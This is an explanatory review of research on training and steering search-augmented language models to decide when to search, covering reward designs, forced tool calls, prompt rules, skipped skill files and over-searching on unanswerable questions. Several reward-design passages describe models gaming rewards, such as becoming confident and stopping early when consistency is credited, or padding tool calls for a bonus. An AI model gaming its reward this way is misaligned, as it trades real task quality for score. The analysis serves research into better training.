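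The small reward for a wrong answer matters most on hard questions. If one search gives the right answer 30% of the time, answering from memory earns a higher reward once memory is right more than 28.5% of the time under the flat penalty, or more than 31% under IKEA. On easy questions, where a search succeeds 80% of the time, the break-even point is 76% under both rewards. IKEA therefore encourages searching more where the model is most likely to be wrong, which probably explains why the model trained with it searched on 97% of the unanswerable questions and the model trained with the flat penalty on only 43%.

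The comparison may not be fair to IKEA. Lin and colleagues retrained it themselves, and with its original settings it answered only 32.3% of questions correctly, with an F1 of 12.4%. They judged that run undertrained and changed the settings. IKEA then made 0.2 fewer searches per question than AdaSearch and scored 0.7 points lower, so the two are about equal if each search is penalized by 0.035 of a correct answer.

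### MetaRAG

In AdaSearch, the model decides only once, at the start, whether to search. But an agent working on a multi-hop question has to decide again after every result. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains this repeated decision by comparing the model's action at each step with its belief about its own ability to answer.

To measure the belief, they show the model the question and everything it has retrieved so far, and ask for a yes or no on whether it can answer confidently. The belief score at step $t$ is

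$$b_t = P_t(\text{Yes}) - P_t(\text{No})$$

which runs from −1 to 1. A step counts as consistent if the score is positive and the model answers, or if it is negative and the model searches. The reward for the whole attempt is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}}\,(1 + \lambda R_{\text{consist}})$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{consist}}$ is the share of steps that were consistent, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

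Suppose a model searches once and then answers correctly. If it believed before searching that it couldn't answer, and afterwards that it could, both the search and the answer are consistent with its beliefs and the reward is 1.10. If it already believed before searching that it could answer, only the answer is consistent and the reward is 1.05. A wrong answer gets no reward, even if every action matched the model's beliefs.

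MetaRAG also changes the prompt. At each step, the software proposes an action at random, either searching or answering, and the model must check whether the proposal is appropriate before choosing. The yes-or-no question about belief appears only in training, so it adds no computation when the model is deployed.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MetaRAG got 41.7% of questions exactly right with 1.60 searches each, averaged over the same seven test sets, compared with 33.6% and 2.45 searches for Search-R1. This comparison overstates MetaRAG's advantage, because Qi and colleagues copied Search-R1's results from another paper. When Lin and colleagues ran Search-R1 on the same model, it reached 38.1% with 1.64 searches.

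A better baseline is GiGPO, which rewards individual steps by comparing attempts that passed through the same state. Qi and colleagues trained it themselves with the same retrieval setup, and it answered 39.8% of questions correctly with 1.32 searches per question. MetaRAG scored 1.9 points higher but used 0.28 more searches per question, which is worthwhile if avoiding one search is worth less than about 0.07 of a correct answer.

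Qi and colleagues also removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Exactly right | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| No reward for consistency | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| No checking of a proposed action | 40.4% | 1.38 |
| Consistency reward on search steps only | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Consistency reward on answer steps only | 42.4% | 2.56 |
| Consistency reward for wrong answers too | 39.6% | 1.12 |

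The consistency reward cut searches by a quarter with almost no loss in accuracy. The gain in accuracy over GiGPO came with the checking prompt. That prompt seems to work through training, because adding it to an already trained GiGPO model slightly lowered accuracy, and removing it from a trained MetaRAG model lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The last row shows why the reward must depend on a correct answer. When wrong answers also earned credit for consistency, the model settled on exactly one search per question on all three single-fact test sets, and its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 41.3% to 36.2%. Under that reward, if every attempt at a question is wrong, the attempts' scores differ only in consistency, so a model can score higher by becoming confident and stopping early.

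Qi and colleagues also had an outside language model, GLM-5.1, check for under-search without access to the belief scores. It marked an answer as premature if the agent should clearly have searched again first. The rate of premature answers was 35.6% for GiGPO and 30.1% for MetaRAG.

In one example, the task was to find another name for the earl associated with Mold Castle. The model trained with GiGPO found Hugh d'Avranches, Earl of Chester, and answered with his title. MetaRAG's software proposed answering at the same point, but the model rejected the proposal because it still lacked the other name. It searched again and found "Hugh the Fat".

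The method is limited by how well a model's uncertainty reflects what it can answer, and training barely improved this. Qi and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty of 7-billion-parameter models separated questions the models could answer from those they couldn't. The AUROC was 59.5% before search training, 58.9% after GiGPO and 60.2% after MetaRAG.

### Penalizing only the needless searches

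A model's knowledge also changes while it trains. Tang, Yang and colleagues found that the share of questions a model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so labels made before training go out of date. Their method, SAAS, makes new labels throughout. For each question, the current model makes one set of attempts without search and one set with it:

- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search on that question lowers the reward for a correct answer.
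- If no attempt without search is right but at least one with search is, the model loses reward only for searches beyond the smallest number that produced a correct answer.
- In all other cases, searching is free.

The penalties start only after accuracy on held-out questions has stopped improving, so the model learns to use the search engine before it learns when not to. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% when the penalties applied from the start, and to 42.8% when the labels were fixed before training.

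SAAS averaged 1.13 searches per question. Search-R1 averaged 1.47 and answered 41.2% of questions correctly. A language model judged the answers, so this accuracy isn't comparable with the exact-match scores for AdaSearch and MetaRAG.

The evaluation measures two kinds of over-search but not under-search, and one result suggests that SAAS skips searches it needs. On Natural Questions, SAAS made 0.72 searches per question and got 43.6% right, while HiPRAG, a rival method, made 1.39 and got 52.5% right. The 7-billion-parameter versions had a similar gap.

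The first labelling rule is a likely cause. For example, if the model makes five attempts without search and each has a 40% chance of being right, at least two will be right about two thirds of the time. In those cases, SAAS will penalize searching even though the model usually gets the question wrong from memory.

### Paying judges to watch each step

According to Qi and colleagues, HiPRAG uses outside language models, rather than the model being trained, to check each training attempt for needless and missing searches. It adds the results to the reward for a correct answer. These judges can identify a premature answer even when the model was confident, which MetaRAG's belief score can't do.

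HiPRAG's training seems to have favoured searching. In Tang, Yang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with 45.9% for SAAS. It was the most accurate model in that comparison, at 49.8% against 48.7%, but it made more than twice as many searches. The judges also make training slow. Qi and colleagues found that MetaRAG trained substantially faster than HiPRAG, though more slowly than GiGPO.

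### Paying for searches and evidence

Other designers worry more about models searching too little, so they reward searching directly. In addition to its 0.1 bonus for searching, *SIGHT* gives 0.2 when the final answer is wrong but the model's notes on its search results contain the correct answer. An attempt that finds the evidence but misreads it therefore scores higher than a wrong guess from memory.

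On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SIGHT answered 37.3% of questions exactly right with an average of 1.71 searches, compared with 32.4% and 2.18 for Search-R1 in the same tests. So a reward that favours searching doesn't necessarily lead to more searches. SIGHT's training also prompts the model to avoid repeated queries and to reconsider after poor results, which probably explains much of the reduction. Removing the reward for evidence lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points and the average number of searches by 0.2. The researchers did not test the 0.1 bonus separately.

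Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, extend the idea to agents that make dozens of tool calls. A judge model grades the answer, and the grade gives a reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ of up to 0.9. The agent then earns a bonus for effort:

$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15)\times R_{\text{acc}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tool calls. A wrong answer gets no bonus, so the agent can't collect reward by searching aimlessly. But a correct answer after 30 calls earns 1.035, and the same answer from memory earns 0.9. An agent whose memory was always right would still earn more by making 30 calls, as long as it then answered correctly at least 87% of the time.

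Training with this reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on three web-search benchmarks, from 51.1% to 59.8%, 32.0% to 35.9%, and 36.4% to 38.5%. Nong and colleagues never tested training without the bonus, so it may have contributed little. Their other experiments suggest that how the agent's context is managed matters. Their software normally keeps all of the agent's reasoning but only the last five tool results in full. Without this context management, an agent trained with the same bonus made 29.5 calls per question instead of 54.9, and its accuracy on the first benchmark was 49.6%. An agent can stop searching because its context is full, and a reward for effort doesn't fix that.

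### No credit without evidence

The most direct way to stop a model from answering from memory is not to reward it for doing so. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) trains an agent that copies facts from its search results into a store and answers from that store. If the agent answers while the store is empty, it gets zero reward, even if the answer is right.

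Its other rewards pay for finding useful facts. The software groups facts that mean the same thing and checks how often attempts that stored them ended in a correct answer. If $N$ attempts stored a fact and $S$ of them were right, its estimated usefulness is

$$\frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1}$$

minus the share of all attempts that were right. Suppose half of the attempts at a question succeed, and three attempts stored a certain fact and all succeeded. The fact is worth $3.5/4 - 0.5 = 0.375$. A fact stored in two failed attempts is worth $0.5/3 - 0.5 = -0.33$. An agent earns reward when it stores a valuable fact, and a fifth of that reward goes to the search that found it.

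With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method answered 51.2% of questions exactly right. Removing the rewards for facts lowered this to 40.5%, with the largest drop on multi-hop questions. The paper doesn't test the zero-reward rule by itself. As described, the rule requires only that the store contain something, so an agent could store an irrelevant fact and still answer from memory. The rule also requires searching for facts the model already knows, which AdaSearch and SAAS were built to avoid.

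### Very small models

For the smallest models, giving up that saving may be right. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that small Qwen3 models search less than large ones, although they know less. To fix this, they used examples instead of rewards, training Qwen3-1.7B on the larger Qwen3-32B's successful attempts to answer HotpotQA questions with a search tool.

Plain training of this kind raised the small model's score for word overlap with the reference answer from 42.3 to 47.9. When the researchers first discarded every example in which the large model relied on its memory, the score rose to 57.6, close to the large model's own 60.3. The small model made 2.47 searches per question, up from 1.72 before any training.

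This is good evidence that training a weaker student on a teacher's correct recollections teaches it to guess, because the two training sets differed mainly in whether they included such recollections. The same explanation remained unconfirmed for MMSearch-R1.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the small model could safely skip some searches. They had it answer from memory the queries it was most confident about:

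| Share of queries answered from memory | Qwen3-32B | Trained Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 0.1 points lost | 1.9 points lost |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 |

The large model could answer a tenth of its queries from memory with almost no loss of accuracy, but the small model could not do this for even a twentieth. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models should always search. HotpotQA is a hard test of selective searching, though, because their small models made several searches per question, and one wrong answer from memory could make the final answer wrong.

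AdaSearch's results are compatible with this conclusion, since its 3-billion-parameter model was also less accurate than the one that always searched. The two papers differ mainly on whether searching less is worth the lost accuracy, which depends on the price of a search and how much the model knows.

### Old encyclopedias and short answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which know far less than the models in commercial chatbots. A larger model could safely skip many more searches, so the choice of reward would matter more, but nobody has shown that the same rewards work for larger models. Skill at simple factual questions also doesn't carry over to hard ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 7-billion-parameter MetaRAG agent answered 3.5% of questions correctly, compared with 2.7% for GiGPO.

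The answers are also short, so most of these methods can score an attempt by comparing a name or a date with a reference. AdaSearch and SAAS depend on doing this many times per question to find out whether the model can answer from memory. A model may be able to write part of a paragraph about a person or a product from memory but need to search for the rest, so a single yes-or-no label for whether to search doesn't fit.

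A more serious problem is that the material is old. Of the reinforcement learning methods that describe their search engine, only LEXIHORIZON trained on live web search. The others used a copy of Wikipedia from around 2018. If a training question is who the president of Venezuela is, and the reference answer is Maduro, a model that remembers Maduro is marked correct every time without searching. AdaSearch would label the question as answerable from memory, SAAS would penalize each search, and MetaRAG would give a confident model its full reward for answering immediately.

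Each method would thus train the model to skip the search on a question whose answer has since changed. Training on fresh questions with live search would reverse the labels on such questions, because remembered answers would be wrong. LEXIHORIZON used live search, but it rewards every tool call equally, so it can't teach a model which questions need one.

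## Taking the search decision away from the model

A developer who uses a commercial model through its maker's API can't retrain it, but can take the search decision away from it. There are four common ways to do this, and each bypasses different steps between question and answer.

| Method | Steps it takes from the model | Steps it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always search before the model answers | Judging the need, calling the tool, often writing the query | Reading and weighing the results |
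| Force a call on certain questions | Judging the need, calling the tool | Writing the query, reading, weighing |
| Put search rules in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | None, though the rules can change its judgment | All of them |
| Put documents in the context | Judging the need, calling the tool, writing the query | Reading and weighing |

None of the four makes the model use the text it receives. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, agents used at most about a third of the supporting documents they found.

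### Searching first and forcing a call

In OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, the search model retrieves from the web before every reply, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. In the newer Responses interface, which OpenAI recommends for new products, the model decides whether to search.

A developer who chooses the optional version can still force a search on particular requests with the tool choice setting. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists a default that lets the model call any number of tools or none, a value that requires at least one call, and a value that requires a particular tool. According to its *Define tools*, Anthropic has offered equivalent settings and enforces them by writing the start of the model's reply. The model then continues from inside a call, so it could no longer begin its reply to the question about Maduro with "That".

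When a search is forced, the model still writes the query, and it may write a worse one. Anthropic notes that when Claude models that accept forced calls are made to call a tool, they start the reply with the call and skip the reasoning that could have come first. Most of the errors Kale traced began with a poor query or a poor source, so forcing could replace some skipped searches with bad ones. The developer also has to turn forcing off after the first search, because a model that must call a tool on every turn can never write its answer.

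Anthropic's newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, return an error for forced calls, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. For an earlier model with the same restriction, Anthropic advised developers to rely on prompting, which doesn't guarantee a search. Developers can more dependably have their own software run the search and add the results to the prompt. This works with any model, and in Kale's test such a pipeline beat built-in search by 19 to 25 points.

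Software that forces a search only on certain questions needs a rule for choosing them. The rule can use the kind of fact involved rather than the model's confidence. Elbadry and colleagues tested a formula that estimates how likely a fact is to have changed. Checking a fifth of the questions, chosen with this formula, caught about half of the outdated answers.

### Search rules in the system prompt

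Developers more often leave the search optional and describe in the system prompt when to use it. A sample prompt from Anthropic includes the rule "Only search the web for queries that you can not confidently answer." Anthropic explains that Claude can be too eager to call tools. But like a low-confidence trigger, this rule misses outdated facts, because the model can be confident about them. The sample also gives today's date and includes an instruction to search for anything that seems to be in the future. That would help with a question about an event in 2026 but not with "Who is the president of Venezuela?"

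Anthropic's instructions to Claude seem to have moved toward more searching. The publisher O'Reilly described an earlier prompt that repeatedly reminded the model not to search for topics it already knew. Leaked System Prompts' *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), an unofficial copy dated 22 April, instead requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and includes the line "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search."

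Anthropic has not confirmed that text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only a version used in some chats with web search turned off. If the copy is genuine, the change is sensible. Models are poor at judging whether they know a fact, but they should find it easier to judge whether it is the kind that changes, such as a price or who holds an office.

A developer can also write the fact itself into the prompt, though this works only for facts that somebody thought to include. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the model would otherwise have denied it. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026. The Opus 5 prompt, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, describes a suspension of access to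 two Anthropic models that happened after the model's training cutoff. It also tells the model to check for newer information when search is available.

Conditional rules affect models differently. Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small, for example, searched at very different rates under the same instruction. Rules that discourage searching also cut searches that models need.

### Documents that agents leave unopened

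The best controlled tests of available but unread documents use agents that work with "skills", which are files of instructions for one kind of task, such as editing a spreadsheet. The agent sees only each skill's name and description until it opens the file. Deciding whether to open a skill is similar to deciding whether to search, because in both cases the agent hasn't seen the text.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three open models 82 tasks, each with the skills it needed, and then added irrelevant skills to the library. With no irrelevant skills, the models opened only 73.6% of the relevant ones. With 1,000, they opened 27.4%, and in more than half of the runs they opened none. They rarely opened a wrong skill instead. When asked only to choose skills from the full list, without doing the task, the same models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones.

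The share of tasks the agents solved fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6%. With no skills, they solved about 29%. In a smaller test on 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 30.9% of the relevant skills, down from 81.3%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A strong agent can often solve a task without reading the skill, so its success rate can stay high even after it stops reading.

Liu and colleagues then moved the choice into a separate step. A model first picked up to five skills, and the working agent saw only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, success rose back to 51.6%, and total tokens fell from about 1.97 million per run to 0.55 million. But the agent still had to open the files. On a subset of ten tasks, the separate step picked 70.6% of the relevant skills and the agent opened only 50.4%, so about 20 points were lost after selection. Telling the agent to plan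 its use of skills before starting did slightly worse, at 44.6%. The researchers didn't test putting the full text of the chosen skills into the context, which would remove the agent's decision about whether to open them.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from early 2026, comes closer to taking the search decision away from the model. Vercel makes Next.js, a framework for building websites, and tested a coding agent on its features that were too new to be in the model's training data.

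| Documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| In a skill the agent could open | 53% |
| In a skill, with an instruction to open it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation always in context | 100% |

In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill. An explicit instruction got it to do so in more than 95% of cases, but its results depended on the wording. When told that it must open the skill, the agent read the documentation first and missed details of the project. It did better when told to explore the project first.

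The last row doesn't quite show that always-present documentation works best, because the context held only an index of files and the agent still had to open the ones it needed. Vercel also added an instruction to prefer retrieval over what the model had learned in training, so the index and the instruction may both have helped. The percentages fit a set of just 19 tasks, in which case the index would have beaten the best skill by four tasks.

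Agents don't always do worse when they leave documents unopened. *mimeo* (2026) tested skills that summarised the views of well-known researchers, and found that agents opened them in only 5 of 16 runs, with results no worse than when the text was always in context. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit from files of project notes, because the near misses it inspected came from faulty engineering, not missing facts. But documentation made a large difference in Vercel's tasks, which depended on facts the model could not have learned.

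These tests used models that are now several releases old. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but they have not yet published results.

### Questions that have no answer

Searching more often takes more money and time, and the results can also lead a model to answer a question it should have declined. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,188 questions to measure this, half of which have answers. The other half are about unknown things ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The two halves have similar wording and length.

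Nine models answered questions with and without a search tool over Wikipedia. They chose whether to search, up to ten times per question, so the study measures the effect of making search available rather than forcing it. With the tool, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

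Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from declining about 60% of the unanswerable questions to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by 12.6 points. At those rates, search increases the number of right responses unless more than about five in six questions have no answer. A false answer may do more harm than a missed one, though, which would lower that threshold.

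The study's main measure of waste is the cost per correct response, which it calls tokens per correctness:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, $x_q$ the number it read and $s_q$ the number of searches. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. A model that writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once per question has a cost of 1,200 per question. If 60% of its responses are right, its TPC is 1,200 / 0.6 = 2,000. Across the nine models, search doubled TPC from 382 to 765.

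The weight on searches looks too low. Xie and colleagues count one search as 500 tokens, based on prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per 1,000 searches, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. TPC also rises with every search, including worthwhile ones, so an increase doesn't prove waste.

A second, more direct measure is how many searches a model needed for each question it got right. The researchers had the model answer from only the first few of its searches, to find the smallest number that still gave a right answer. Six models averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than needed, but only about a quarter of a search per question, or about a quarter of a cent at current prices. The figures exclude questions the models got wrong.

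Xie and colleagues looked for conditions that make over-searching worse:

- **Reasoning.** Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled TPC, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 0.5 points and correct refusals fell by 1.2, both too small to mean much. A deep research system built on the same model reached a TPC of about 38,900. The evidence that reasoning wastes tokens is therefore strong, but the evidence that it makes models worse at declining is weak.
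- **Noisy retrieval.** When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a web crawl that excluded it, TPC rose 3.6-fold, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about a point. Longer documents could explain part of that rise. Live web search gave the best answers, at 72.3%, and the fewest correct refusals, at 46.5%.
- **Long conversations.** GPT-4o-mini declined fewer unanswerable questions after a run of answerable ones, but not after a run of unanswerable ones. TPC rose with length in both cases, as it would from the longer context alone.

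The content of the results mattered more than any of these. Models declined only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every relevant document seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% when every relevant document suggested that there was no answer. Documents suggesting that a question has no answer are rare, because people seldom write about what nobody knows.

The researchers tried four remedies on six of the models, without any training:

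| Remedy | Right on answerable questions | Correctly declined | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that declining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show it examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have it first judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents to the library that suggest there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

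The three prompts raised scores by 10 to 13 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by less than two on answerable ones. Without search or such prompts, the same six models declined to answer about 52% of the unanswerable questions. A developer can therefore keep the benefit of search and get more refusals on unanswerable questions than the models gave without it. The grader was a language model that agreed with a human on 84 of 100 responses, so small differences between the remedies are unreliable.

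### Where a forced search is the better default

Forcing a search only affects questions the model would have answered without searching. It is worthwhile if searching raises accuracy on those questions by more than $c$, the cost of a search.

The result of that test depends on the model. On the entity requests in *To Call or Not to Call*, compulsory search gained 0.13 per extra search for Mistral Small 3.1, about 0.06 for GPT-OSS-120B and less than 0.02 for Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.5. If $c$ is 0.05, forcing search is clearly worthwhile for Mistral, roughly breaks even for GPT-OSS and is not worthwhile for the other two. On short factual questions, compulsory search made GPT-5.5 less accurate.

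When the four models in Kale's test skipped the search on questions about facts that change, they got none of the answers right. For each of them, forcing a search on such questions is therefore worthwhile if it succeeds more than one time in twenty. A search should be the default for questions about who holds an office, what something costs, what the law is or how the latest version of a program works, whether or not the question contains a word like "currently". It should also be the default for questions about a company's internal documents, which no model has learned, and for nearly all factual questions put to very small models.

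A strong model should usually decide for itself whether to search for stable facts. When a question is missing a detail, such as whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state, the model needs to ask the user more than it needs to search, because results about either one would make that reading look correct. When a question may not have an answer yet, such as one about the result of next year's election, a forced search should come with an instruction that the model may decline to answer.
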